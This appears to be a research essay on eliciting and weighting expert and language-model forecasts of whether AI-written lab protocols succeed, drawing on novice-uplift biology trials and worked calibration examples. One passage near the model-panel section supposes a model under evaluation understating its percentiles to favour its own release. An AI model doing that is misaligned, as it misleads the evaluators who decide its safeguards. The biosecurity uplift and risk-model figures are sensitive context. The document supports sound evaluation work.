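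Most of the virologists' error came from overestimating how many beginners would finish without AI. They expected 30% to finish with only the internet, or about 23 people, but only five did. Perhaps virologists seldom see a beginner work without a teacher. The trial's designers made a similar mistake, even after consulting experts and running pilot tests. However, they underestimated beginners at cell culture. They expected it to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group succeeded.

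### Subject knowledge and forecasting skill

The superforecasters came closest and the virologists did worst, but the groups were small. Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else and found p-values of 0.065 for the group with models and 0.179 for the internet group. When they compared the superforecasters with all the experts, the p-values were 0.239 and 0.727. None is below the usual 0.05 threshold. But the tests compare averages, which a few very high forecasts can shift while hardly affecting the median, so they provide little evidence about the medians in the table.

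The second test was a bootstrap, in which Parry and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples from the people they had surveyed and recalculated the medians. In more than 75% of the samples, the superforecasters gave the lowest forecasts, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. They call this order robust, which seems too strong if it may change in nearly a quarter of the samples.

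The respondents also gave percentile forecasts, and Parry and colleagues ranked them by their s-scores on 12 questions whose answers came from the trial. An s-score rewards percentiles that are both accurate and informative. The quantile score, on which lower is better, shows how such a rule works. Suppose three people forecast the success rate with models, which turned out to be 5.2%. The first gives 2%, 16% and 40% as her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, and scores 7.3. The second gives 20%, 40% and 60%, and scores 34.2. The third gives 1%, 40% and 80%, and scores 21.4. Comparing medians would not distinguish the second forecaster from the third, but the quantile score penalizes the second more because she was confident in a range that excluded the result.

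The top fifth of respondents were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. If group membership made no difference to the scores, the chance of having no virologist in the top 15 would be about 1.5%. Parry and colleagues admit that the cut-off at one fifth is arbitrary, so this isn't a rigorous test, but it is better evidence than the p-values that the virologists forecast less accurately.

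This evidence comes from only one trial. The 12 questions resemble seed questions that share a cause, because a forecaster who overestimated beginners would have been wrong on most of them. Success rates were also low in both groups, so anyone who habitually gives low forecasts would have looked skilful. Separating skill from that habit would also require trials in which beginners did surprisingly well. Parry and colleagues likewise decline to draw a firm conclusion from a single noisy result.

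An evaluator choosing a panel for the lysozyme recipe could reasonably add two or three superforecasters to the crystallographers and score them all on the same seed questions. Replacing the crystallographers would be a mistake, because a superforecaster who knows that most treatments help less than people hope has a good starting point but cannot recognize a wrong salt concentration.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

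Forecasters could have overestimated the participants' laboratory skills or the quality of the models' advice. The difference matters to an evaluator because a specialist reading a protocol might catch bad advice but cannot judge the skill of whoever will do the lab work.

At first, the evidence suggested that participants failed because of poor manual technique. In the DNA task, 56 people with access to models seemed to have asked for the right materials, but only 12 succeeded. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many had asked for wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 29 people were following a plan that could have worked. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the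 original count.

The 41% is probably too high for beginners in general, because the people who got a workable plan may also have been more careful at the bench. But the models' mistakes clearly ruined many participants' chances of success. Rodriguez and colleagues add that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly worded questions better. A forecast that was far too high for mid-2025 models could therefore be about right for newer ones.

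Some of the same researchers (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that people overrate the obstacle posed by tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from practice and is hard to write down. They say a beginner can learn basic techniques in days or weeks, and only the judgment needed for new problems takes years. The cell-culture result supports them. But they base much of their argument on their own long laboratory experience, and the virologists in the survey, who also had such experience, greatly overestimated what beginners could do in eight weeks.

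Results from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) look more favourable to the models. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for a virology task with a model as with the internet alone. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that laboratory work has since shown model-written protocols to be feasible. These findings are compatible with Active Site's, because writing a feasible protocol is different from carrying one out, and success with a model does not show that the model was needed. In Active Site's internet group, 55% managed cell culture without a model.

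### What a reader of the protocol would miss

A much smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory shows how a procedure that is sound in theory can still fail. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce proinsulin, the protein from which the body makes insulin. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. A technician had already completed the task with the same materials, so everyone knew it was possible.

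| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Proinsulin found in the final sample | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The difference at the first attempt could easily be luck. If o1 made no difference, at least three of the four first-attempt successes would fall in the o1 group by chance about 26% of the time. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, so the completion rates are higher than participants would have achieved alone.

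The last row is more useful to someone writing a target question. One person in each group passed every intermediate check, but the final measurement found no proinsulin. Seven of the ten people therefore finished all the stages, but only five made the product. A panel that reads the protocol and agrees that each stage looks achievable is forecasting the first number, while the evaluator probably wants the second.

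During preparation, Romero-Severson and colleagues also tried a version of ChatGPT that worked with speech and video. It often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. A reviewer who didn't know that particular machine could miss the error. The problem seemed to disappear when the researchers switched to o1. But o1's answers were so long and detailed that they slowed people down, although a reviewer might well have rated them higher for thoroughness.

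Both problems are reasons to show the panel more than the protocol's text. For the lysozyme recipe, the experts should also see a list of the actual equipment, preferably with photographs. One of them could walk through the recipe at the bench without running it and report to the others before they give their percentiles.

### On paper tests the error went the other way

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes an earlier survey in which the institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about AI and biological risk. One question was when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in a virology experiment. The median forecast was after 2030, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy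 of Safeguards*. When researchers ran the comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025.

Of the 46 experts, 78% had a doctorate and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. But the question was mainly about how fast AI would progress, which biologists have no special expertise in predicting. The superforecasters also expected a wait of several years, so forecasting skill did not prevent the error.

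Experts therefore underrated AI on a written test and overrated what beginners would achieve with it at the bench. The two surveys had different respondents and asked different kinds of question, so they can't support a correction factor. Other evidence does show a gap between written and physical results. Righetti, one of the leaders of the Active Site trial, notes in a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) compares the trial with a study in which beginners answered biology questions on a screen. Beginners with models were about four times as accurate as those without, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. At the bench, the pooled estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement, so a forecast based on the screen result would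 have been far too high.

The surveys also cast some doubt on asking experts what they would believe if something happened. In the earlier survey, the median expert put the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on the test. After o3 matched them, the 77 forecasters for the Active Site trial gave a median of 0.3% for a similar event. The comparison is loose because the respondents were mostly of different kinds and the second definition also counted economic damage. But an evaluator who plans to act on a conditional forecast should ask the panel again once the condition is met.

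### New forecasts, and more skilled hands

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. They also predicted the results of repeating the trial with newer models. Their median forecast for the group with models was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

For 2026, the middle half of the forecasts ranged from 6% to 7.5%. This close agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. Even if the true rate were exactly 7%, a new group of 77 people would produce a result in that range less than one time in five. The forecasters may also have stayed too close to the 5.2% they had just learned. They did not have the later evidence that many participants had followed bad advice of a kind that newer models often avoid. Active Site plans to repeat the study, which would test these forecasts.

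A repeat of the Active Site survey would still concern beginners. *From Protocol to Pipette* points out that researchers have hardly studied what happens when a beginner designs an experiment with AI and a trained technician or robot carries it out. The few published runs of AI-written protocols, such as those by OpenAI and by Jiang and colleagues, come without forecasts from an independent panel, so it is unknown whether specialists would be too optimistic about those as well. Their largest error in the survey was about what beginners can do alone, which should matter less when the lab work is done by the kind of technician they work with every day. They might even be too pessimistic about a newer model's design.

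An evaluator can find out which error a panel is making by including two recipes in the seed questions. The same technician would follow a textbook recipe 20 times and an AI-written one 20 times, and the experts would give percentiles for both. An expert whose estimates are too high for both has probably misjudged the technician or the laboratory. An expert who is right about the textbook recipe but wrong about the AI-written one has probably misjudged the model. Forty crystallization runs would cost very little compared with the Active Site trial, which Righetti puts at $1.9 million and more than a year's work for a team of four.

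## Language models as members of the panel

An evaluator could also add language models to the lysozyme panel and score them like the crystallographers. Models are cheap to query. The main experiments in *Scalable Delphi* (2026), in which models estimated cyber risks and sea-level rise, cost about $530 for 3,715 calls. Models can also answer hundreds of seed questions, while a human panel rarely has time for more than fifteen or twenty. But the laboratory still has to supply the true answers. At 20 runs each, 200 new seed experiments would take 4,000 laboratory runs, so most of the extra seeds would have to come from old notebooks.

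If a model answers 200 seeds and the crystallographers answer only ten, the analyst should use N = 10 in everyone's calibration score. Otherwise a model whose 90% ranges contain 79% of the true values would get almost no weight, just because it answered more seeds.

### A simulated panel

*Scalable Delphi* uses one language model to simulate an expert panel. Five copies of the model receive different personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and each gives an estimate with reasons. A mediator summarizes the answers without saying who gave them, and the copies revise their estimates. The main tests used GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since surpassed.

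Researchers had already measured AI agents' success rates on three cybersecurity benchmarks, so one set of tests asked the panel to estimate an agent's rate from its description and the other agents' results. The estimates correlated with the measured rates at between 0.91 and 0.98. On Cybench, the error was 4.5 percentage points with GPT-5.1 and 4.9 with Opus 4.1. These estimates are accurate, but the panel could see the results of many similar systems, and one persona made its estimate just by placing the agent between a stronger and a weaker one. An evaluator seldom has measurements for a dozen recipes that closely resemble the new one.

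The other tests used language models to repeat three studies originally done with human experts. In one, two human panels had estimated how likely attackers with AI help would be to succeed. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first panel's by 5.0 points on average and Opus 4.1's by 12.8, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. The models agreed less closely with experts on the ice sheets' contribution to sea level by 2050 under high warming. Both gave medians of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120, even though the human study was published before either model's training ended. The true answers are unknown in all three studies, so these tests measure the models' agreement with experts, not their accuracy.

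A study of ransomware shows how members of a simulated panel can make the same mistake. According to its worksheet, 30% of victims pay, and those who pay lose $550,000 on average. The human experts took the question to be about victims who pay. Four of the five personas in each model's panel instead multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000. Discussion made this worse, because the one Opus persona that had interpreted the question as the humans did cut its answer from $575,000 to $275,000 after seeing the summary. After the researchers reworded the question, every persona started within 6% of $550,000. An analyst could use models to find ambiguous wording before the experts see a question.

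Estimates from models are also easy to update. When the researchers added ice-sheet observations from after 2018 to the briefing, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11 to 28%. Human experts who repeat an elicitation may stay too close to their earlier answers. A new copy of a model avoids this problem because it has no record of earlier answers.

### Weighting several models

*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* applies Cooke's idea of weighting by seed performance to panels of different models. Each model spreads its probability over the options of a multiple-choice exam question. For each subject, a model's weight is proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the right answers on the seed questions. This weight replaces the calibration and information scores that Hanea and Nane describe. A model with a mean of 0.8 gets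 only twice the weight of one with 0.4, whereas calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a public set of difficult exam questions.

| Panel | Best single model | Equal weights | Performance weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three strong models | 87.8% | 86.0% | 88.0% |
| Seven models of mixed quality | 88.0% | 83.8% | 87.8% |

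Weighting clearly beat equal weights on the mixed panel, but it did no better than the best model alone, except that it made fewer confident mistakes. The best model gave a wrong answer more than 70% probability on 3.3% of questions, compared with 1.8% for the weighted panel. Equal weights reduced confident mistakes just as much.

The researchers then added unreliable members. In the hardest test, five artificial experts who were confidently wrong about economics joined three real models. Accuracy on economics questions was 67% with equal weights, 85% when each member had one weight for all subjects, and 89% when the weights came from economics seeds alone. This is good evidence that weighting can protect a panel from members who fail the seeds, though not from a member who does well on the seeds and badly on the target. The exam questions had been public for years, so some of the weights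 may reflect memorized answers.

### Percentiles from models

Several studies have asked models for ranges. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) used problems that call for rough numerical estimates. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked for 400 population statistics, such as how common a disease is. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) used 1,000 numbers from news articles that appeared after the models' training. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) gave models the plans of economics studies and asked how large the effects would be.

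| Study | Stated coverage of the ranges | True values inside them |
|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | 99% | 65% on average |
| Hobor and colleagues | 95% | 9 to 44% |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | 90% | 79% for the best of 11 models |
| Vivalt | 80% | 75 to 83% for five models, 65% for a sixth |

Vivalt's results are the most encouraging, and they include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra. The models' errors tended to be larger where their ranges were wider, so the widths partly indicated which effects were hard to predict. But many effects in economics are close to zero, which may make them easier to predict than a crystal count. An 80% range also tests the extremes less than the classical model's 90% range.

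An analyst with enough seeds can use conformal prediction to correct ranges that are too narrow. Suppose a model has answered 19 seeds. For each one, the analyst divides the distance between the model's best estimate and the truth by the width of its range. To get a 90% range, she takes the 18th smallest ratio. If it is 1.5, a range of 9 to 11 around an estimate of 10 becomes 7 to 13, because the new range extends 1.5 times the old width of 2 on each side of the estimate. Hobor and colleagues set the correction on 30% of their questions and tested it on the rest, where coverage rose close to the intended 95% in most cases. The correction works only if the target resembles the seeds, and it makes the ranges less informative.

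The evidence on laboratory results is less favourable. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models to predict the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models were right 14 to 26% of the time and human experts about 20%. But the humans' accuracy rose from about 5% on experiments they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% however confident they were. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) showed models a series of biological results and asked for the probability that a hypothesis was true. The models were underconfident and scored about as well as a forecaster who always gives the base rate. Training them with proper scoring rules improved their calibration.

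*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to an AI-written protocol. It gave twelve recent models descriptions of different versions of a real laboratory experiment, such as 13 versions of a chemical reaction, and asked them to rank the versions by their results. The models had up to eight hours and could run calculations and search the web, but not for the results. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores 0 on average. On published experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, scoring 0.48 on the 44 of 100 tasks for which it gave a ranking.

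Models predicted their own score in 63 of their reports. The median prediction was 0.61 and the median result was 0.49, and the predictions had almost no relation to the results. A model's stated confidence is therefore no substitute for scoring its answers. GPT-6 Astra typically cost five times as much per task at its highest reasoning setting as at its medium setting, but it ranked the experiments no better.

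### Seeds the models have already seen

A seed question cannot test a model's judgment if the answer was in its training data. The best remedy is to use unpublished results. Tu and colleagues did this with 16 tasks drawn from experiments on antibodies, chemical reactions and battery electrolytes. Twelve of the 13 combinations of model and settings ranked the results better than chance, so the models were not relying on memory alone.

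Future results serve the same purpose, but a publication date after the end of training doesn't guarantee that a model hasn't seen the result, because a researcher may have presented it at a conference a year earlier. Vivalt therefore searched for earlier disclosures in talks, abstracts and news reports, and asked the models whether they remembered any results. The models reported remembering none from the 39 papers that passed the search, but they did remember some from papers it had excluded.

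An analyst who has to use older seeds can check whether the model has memorized the answers by asking for them without background material. In *Scalable Delphi*, GPT-5.1 was off by 18.9 points when it gave Cybench success rates from memory, compared with 4.5 when it had the other agents' results. Opus 4.1 was off by 13.4 points from memory and 4.9 with those results. This suggests that the more accurate estimates did not come from memory, although a model may recognize an answer that it cannot recall unprompted. For the lysozyme panel, new runs of harmless recipes avoid the problem, provided the laboratory keeps the results off the internet until every model has answered.

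### Ten personas are not ten experts

Giving one model several personas adds little variety. In the ransomware study, different personas on the same model initially differed by 2.4 percentage points per question, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the personas had seen the summary, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. In the study with two human panels, replacing the security specialists with five superforecaster personas changed the results by only two or three points.

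Different models can also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they are more likely to agree if they have the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size. More accurate models also agree more in their errors, so an evaluator who selects only the most accurate models may get a panel with more shared errors.

Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 yes-or-no questions. These correlations overstate how similar the models' forecasts are, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. For example, two people who independently answer 50% to every question have perfectly correlated errors.

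Tu and colleagues avoid this difficulty by comparing the rankings directly. The models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.52 with one another but only 0.33 with the measurements. In one unpublished experiment, a laboratory dissolved the same battery salt in different solvents. Every model ranked the solutions by conductivity almost perfectly, with scores of 0.89 to 0.95. But no model scored above 0.07 when ranking them by the range of voltages they could withstand, so averaging those rankings would hardly have helped.

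One mistake the models share is assuming that a result rises or falls steadily with a condition such as temperature or concentration. Where such a condition varied, a quarter of the models' rankings followed this steady pattern, compared with 11% of the measured rankings. The assumption could lead to wrong predictions about lysozyme crystallization, because the protein stays dissolved with too little salt and forms a shapeless sludge with too much.

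The analyst can measure shared errors on the seed questions. If the errors of ten models correlate at 0.5, their average is only about as accurate as that of two independent models, since 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5) is 1.8. Bad luck at the bench affects everyone's errors, so the analyst can compare the correlation among the models' errors with that among the crystallographers'. If the models' errors correlate more strongly, the analyst could have the models share one expert's weight. Researchers have measured shared errors many times, but nobody has shown that this weighting improves a protocol panel's forecasts.

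Each seed question should also go to the model in a separate session. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found no detectable link between a model's errors on different questions when the model answered them independently. A link appeared when all the questions shared worked examples or a random-number setting.

### The model that wrote the protocol

The model that wrote the lysozyme recipe is a poor choice to judge it. If it has learned the wrong salt concentration, it will put that concentration in the recipe and then give the recipe a high chance of success. A related model may have learned the same mistake. The evaluator should therefore prefer models from other developers, and include other recipes by the model that wrote this one among the seeds. A model that shares its mistakes would be too optimistic about those recipes but not about human-written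 ones. None of the studies above had models forecast the results of protocols they had written, so the size of this problem is unknown.

A model under evaluation might also misstate its view, giving low percentiles for a recipe that it predicts would work, if its training has made it tend to favour its own release. As with human experts who have a conflict of interest, scoring offers little protection against this unless the seeds look just like the targets, which is easiest to achieve when the seeds are about experiments not yet run. The artificial members in the weighting study do not test this remedy, because they failed the seeds openly.

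*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) shows that a small predictor can recover percentiles from a model's internal activity without the model writing anything. The predictor learned from the model's own answers, so it would probably reproduce false answers too. It is safer to leave the model under evaluation and its close relatives out of the pool and record their answers only for comparison.

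Safety filters may remove some models from the panel. In the study by Tu and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 56% of the published tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 refused 69%, including every medical one. Someone evaluating a dangerous protocol would need versions without these filters, or the panel would include only the models that answered.

The crystallographers should give their percentiles before they see the models' answers, and the evaluator should report the two pools separately. If the human pool gives the recipe a 60% chance and the model pool gives it 20%, an average of 40% would hide the disagreement. *Scalable Delphi* puts human and model estimates side by side, but without true values it cannot show which deserve more weight. To find out, an evaluator can give both pools the same unpublished seeds.

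## A full elicitation for an AI-designed protocol, with numbers

The protocol in this example is to put the gene for a green fluorescent protein into harmless laboratory bacteria and measure how brightly they glow. Many biology students have done some version of it. A language model has written the plan and the script for a pipetting robot, and an evaluator wants to know whether the protocol would work. Every figure about the panel, its schedule and its costs is invented, but the calculations are real.

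The evaluator is using this protocol to rehearse expert elicitation for protocols that nobody should run. A technician could run this one in about a week, so it wouldn't be worth convening a panel just to learn the result.

### The question and the answers

The panel predicts the brightness of the final culture as a percentage of the brightness of a control culture that already carries a working gene. A run succeeds if the final culture is at least 50% as bright as the control. A technician loads the robot with fresh materials, starts the script and changes nothing. A colleague who doesn't know which culture is which then measures the brightness.

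Four experts answer, too few for a real panel but few enough to follow by hand. They also answer ten seed questions about the brightness of other cultures. Six of these are about harmless protocols that the evaluator's laboratory will run over the next month, and the same model wrote three of those protocols. The other four questions come from another laboratory's notebooks, chosen at random so that failures had a fair chance of being included.

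| Expert | Seed results in the four bins | Calibration | Information | Target percentiles (5th, 50th, 95th) | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning specialist | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.9 | 2, 35, 80 | 0.35 |
| Protein chemist | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 5, 50, 110 | 0.50 |
| Robot engineer | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 30, 75, 105 | 0.75 |
| Laboratory head | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 | 1.6 | 50, 90, 105 | 0.95 |

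The analyst calculates the last column from the percentiles, spreading probability evenly between them. For the cloning specialist, this gives a 65% probability below the threshold of 50 and 35% above it.

### Why the surest expert loses influence

The analyst multiplies each expert's two scores and divides by the total, without a cut-off.

| Expert | Calibration × information | Weight | Weight × probability of success |
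|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning specialist | 0.495 | 0.50 | 0.174 |
| Protein chemist | 0.415 | 0.42 | 0.209 |
| Robot engineer | 0.080 | 0.08 | 0.060 |
| Laboratory head | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Total | 0.993 | 1 | 0.45 |

The pooled probability of success is 0.45. With equal weights it would be 0.64.

Most of the difference comes from the laboratory head. His ranges are the most informative on the panel, with an information score about three times the protein chemist's. But six of the ten seed results fell outside his 90% ranges, and his calibration score is about 1/460 of the chemist's. To get as much weight as the chemist, he would need an information score of about 230, far higher than he could reach by narrowing his ranges.

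His 95% may still be right. The seed questions show that he tends to be overconfident, which is a reason to discount his number, but they don't test his reasons for thinking this protocol will work.

A cut-off would make little difference here. The usual cut-off of 0.05 removes only the laboratory head and leaves the answer at 0.45. Keeping just the cloning specialist and the chemist gives 0.42, and keeping the chemist alone gives 0.50. The success criterion matters more. If the evaluator had accepted a culture 25% as bright as the control, the same percentiles would have given 0.71. The evaluator has to fix the criterion first, because someone who wanted a particular answer could get it more easily by changing the criterion than by adjusting the weights.

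### Leaving out experts and seeds

The analyst next checks how much the answer depends on any one person, by removing each expert in turn and recalculating the weights.

| Expert left out | Performance weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Cloning specialist | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Protein chemist | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Robot engineer | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Laboratory head | 0.45 | 0.53 |

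With performance weights, the answer depends most on the cloning specialist. Without her estimate, the evaluator would have reported a probability above one half. The evaluator should find out why she is more pessimistic than the others before relying on 0.45.

The analyst can run the same test on the seed questions by leaving out one, scoring everyone on the other nine and pooling the target answers again. The robot engineer's calibration score rises from 0.10 to 0.27 if the dropped question was one of her four misses, and falls to 0.06 if it wasn't. Her weight therefore ranges from about 5% to 19%. The pooled probability varies much less, staying between 0.43 and 0.48 whichever question the analyst drops, if the information scores stay the same.

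A single result can change a calibration score a lot. In *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) show that one extra miss in 13 questions lowers the best possible score from 0.93 to 0.53. One extra miss on this panel could lower the protein chemist's score from 0.83 to 0.31 and halve his weight. The pooled probability would fall only to 0.43, because most of his lost weight would go to the cloning specialist, whose probability is not far from his. It would have moved much more if the panel's two best experts had said 0.10 and 0.90.

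*Cooke's Classical Model*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft by de Nooy (2025), applied these checks to real panels, removing each expert and each seed once from the 49 studies since 2006. Removing an expert hardly changed the calibration of performance-weighted combinations on panels of 21 or more experts, but often changed it on smaller ones. The pattern was weaker for seeds. Item weights became steadier with about 17 or more questions, while global weights showed no clear trend.

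When experts were removed, global weights with the best cut-off were the most stable method or tied for most stable in 52% of the studies, compared with 31% for equal weights. This is less reassuring than it looks because a cut-off often gives several experts no weight, and removing one of them usually changes nothing. On the fluorescent-protein panel, if a cut-off keeps only the cloning specialist and the chemist, the answer stays the same when either of the other two is removed. But removing the cloning specialist would move it from 0.42 to 0.50, and removing the chemist would move it to 0.35. The stability measure behind the 52% also uses only the rank order of the scores, so a tiny change can count as much as a large one. An evaluator should report the largest change in the target answer, not an average or a rank.

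### Finding out who disagrees, and why

A discrepancy analysis measures how far each expert's assessments are from the pool's, using relative information, as the calibration score does. For the cloning specialist, the discrepancy on the success question is 0.35 × ln(0.35/0.447) + 0.65 × ln(0.65/0.553), or 0.02. It is 0.01 for the chemist, 0.19 for the robot engineer and 0.60 for the laboratory head. A full analysis would compare the complete distributions on every question.

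The low figures are partly an illusion, because the pool consists mostly of the cloning specialist and the chemist. Compared with a pool of the other three experts, the cloning specialist's discrepancy is 0.08, about four times as large. (De Nooy uses "discrepancy" for something else, the difference between one pooled result and another.)

The analyst can use a large discrepancy to decide whom to ask, though it doesn't mean that an expert is wrong. The laboratory head explains that his group has used a similar script on the same robot for two years and that it rarely fails. The cloning specialist has noticed that the model's plan makes the robot transfer half a microlitre several times, and she thinks that volume is too small for the robot to measure reliably.

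Both reasons are easy to check. The laboratory can look up how often the similar script failed, and the robot engineer can have the robot transfer half a microlitre of dye and measure the result in an afternoon. Suppose the records support the laboratory head, and the chemist therefore raises his probability from 0.50 to 0.65. The pooled probability then rises from 0.45 to 0.51. The laboratory head's own estimate still has almost no weight, but his information has changed the result because a colleague who is better at judging uncertainty used it. This requires the analyst to collect the experts' reasons before their final private answers.

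### Schedule and staff

The schedule depends mostly on how long the seed experiments take.

| Week | Work | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fix the target question, success criterion and threshold for action; choose the seeds | Analyst, molecular biologist |
| 2 | Try the questions on two outsiders; recruit the panel; collect conflict-of-interest forms | Analyst, molecular biologist |
| 3 | Train the experts for half a day; collect private answers to all the questions | Analyst, experts |
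| 4 | Discuss the target; collect revised private answers | Facilitator, experts |
| 4 to 7 | Run the six new seed experiments | Technician |
| 8 | Score, pool and check; repeat the calculation independently | Analyst, second analyst |
| 9 | Write the report and make the decision | Analyst, evaluator |
| 10 | Run the target protocol | Technician |

The technician should not see the experts' answers until the seed results are in, because a technician who knows the panel expects a failure may be less careful. The second analyst needs only a day or two, but a spreadsheet mistake could change the answer more than any one expert could.

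Before the decision, the analyst might spend 20 days on the elicitation, the technician 15, the molecular biologist eight, the facilitator four, the second analyst two and the four experts a day and a half each. That makes 55 working days, about eleven times as long as running the protocol. Without seed questions, the panel might take 30 working days.

Hemming and colleagues conclude that performance weights can improve a group's judgments but are not guaranteed to, and they leave decision-makers to judge whether the effort is worthwhile. In this example, the seed questions changed the answer from 0.64 to 0.45. Whether that change justifies 25 days depends on the threshold for action.

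### One page for the decision-maker

The person who makes the decision may read only one page, so it should contain everything that could change the decision. A filled-in template for the fluorescent-protein panel might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Will one run give a culture at least 50% as bright as the control? |
| Conditions | Trained technician, named robot, fresh materials, no changes to the script |
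| Panel | Four experts; fields and conflicts of interest attached, names held separately |
| Seeds | Ten: six run for this panel, four from notebooks; chosen before recruitment |
| Calibration scores | 0.55, 0.83, 0.10 and 0.0018 |
| Pooled probability | 0.45 with performance weights, 0.64 with equal weights |
| Leaving out one expert | 0.41 to 0.54 |
| Leaving out one seed | 0.43 to 0.48 |
| Looser success criterion | 0.71 if 25% of the control's brightness is enough |
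| Highest view | 0.95: a similar script rarely fails on this robot |
| Lowest view | 0.35: the plan uses volumes too small for the robot |
| Unchecked facts | Failure records of the similar script; accuracy at half a microlitre |
| Threshold for action | 0.25, with the date on which the evaluator set it |
| Follow-up | Date of the run and who will publish the result |

The analyst should report the result to at most two decimal places, since it changes by several hundredths across the checks. An appendix should list every expert's percentiles under a code name, so that a reviewer can reproduce the calculation and try other weights.

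### From a probability to a decision

Suppose the same numbers had come from a panel on a dangerous protocol, and the evaluator must decide whether to tighten the safeguards on the model that wrote it. Tightening them is unnecessary if the protocol would have failed, while leaving them as they are misses a danger if it would have worked. If a missed danger is three times as bad as unnecessary safeguards, tightening is better whenever the probability that the protocol works is above 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25.

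| Cost of a missed danger, relative to unnecessary safeguards | Act above | Performance weights (0.45) | Equal weights (0.64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.50 | Don't act | Act |
| 3 times | 0.25 | Act | Act |
| 10 times | 0.09 | Act | Act |

The choice of weights doesn't matter here for an evaluator who thinks a missed danger is much worse than unnecessary safeguards. It would matter if the experts' probabilities were mostly between 2% and 20%, which is probably more common for a difficult protocol.

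A strict calculation of expected loss needs only one probability, which includes the experts' doubts about the protocol but not doubts about the method. Ten seed questions determine the weights only roughly, and another competent analyst might have used equal weights. The evaluator should therefore also report an upper estimate, which for this panel would be 0.64. If the pooled probability and the upper estimate fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the panel has not settled whether the risk exceeds it.

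The upper estimate should be the highest result from any defensible pooling method, not the highest individual answer. On a panel of ten or more, somebody will often say 0.95, and always acting on that number would make the other answers irrelevant. The report should still include the minority view, stated as a reason that someone can check. If it were left out and the decision went wrong, nobody would know whether an expert had foreseen the problem, and it would be harder to learn from the outcome.

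Developers already lean towards caution when they cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5.1 says it is difficult to be fully confident whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons. The company still applies the safeguards for a model that could. In effect it acts on an upper estimate, but without a number, outsiders can't tell how cautious it is.

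### The number in a larger risk model

Knowing that a protocol would work is only part of estimating the harm it could do. Righetti's model of attacks by lone individuals has six parameters: how many people of a given kind there are, what share could do the laboratory work, what share the authorities would stop, what share would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die. In the main scenario, AI raises the share of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering who could do the laboratory work from about 1% to 11%. The annual probability of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% to about 1%.

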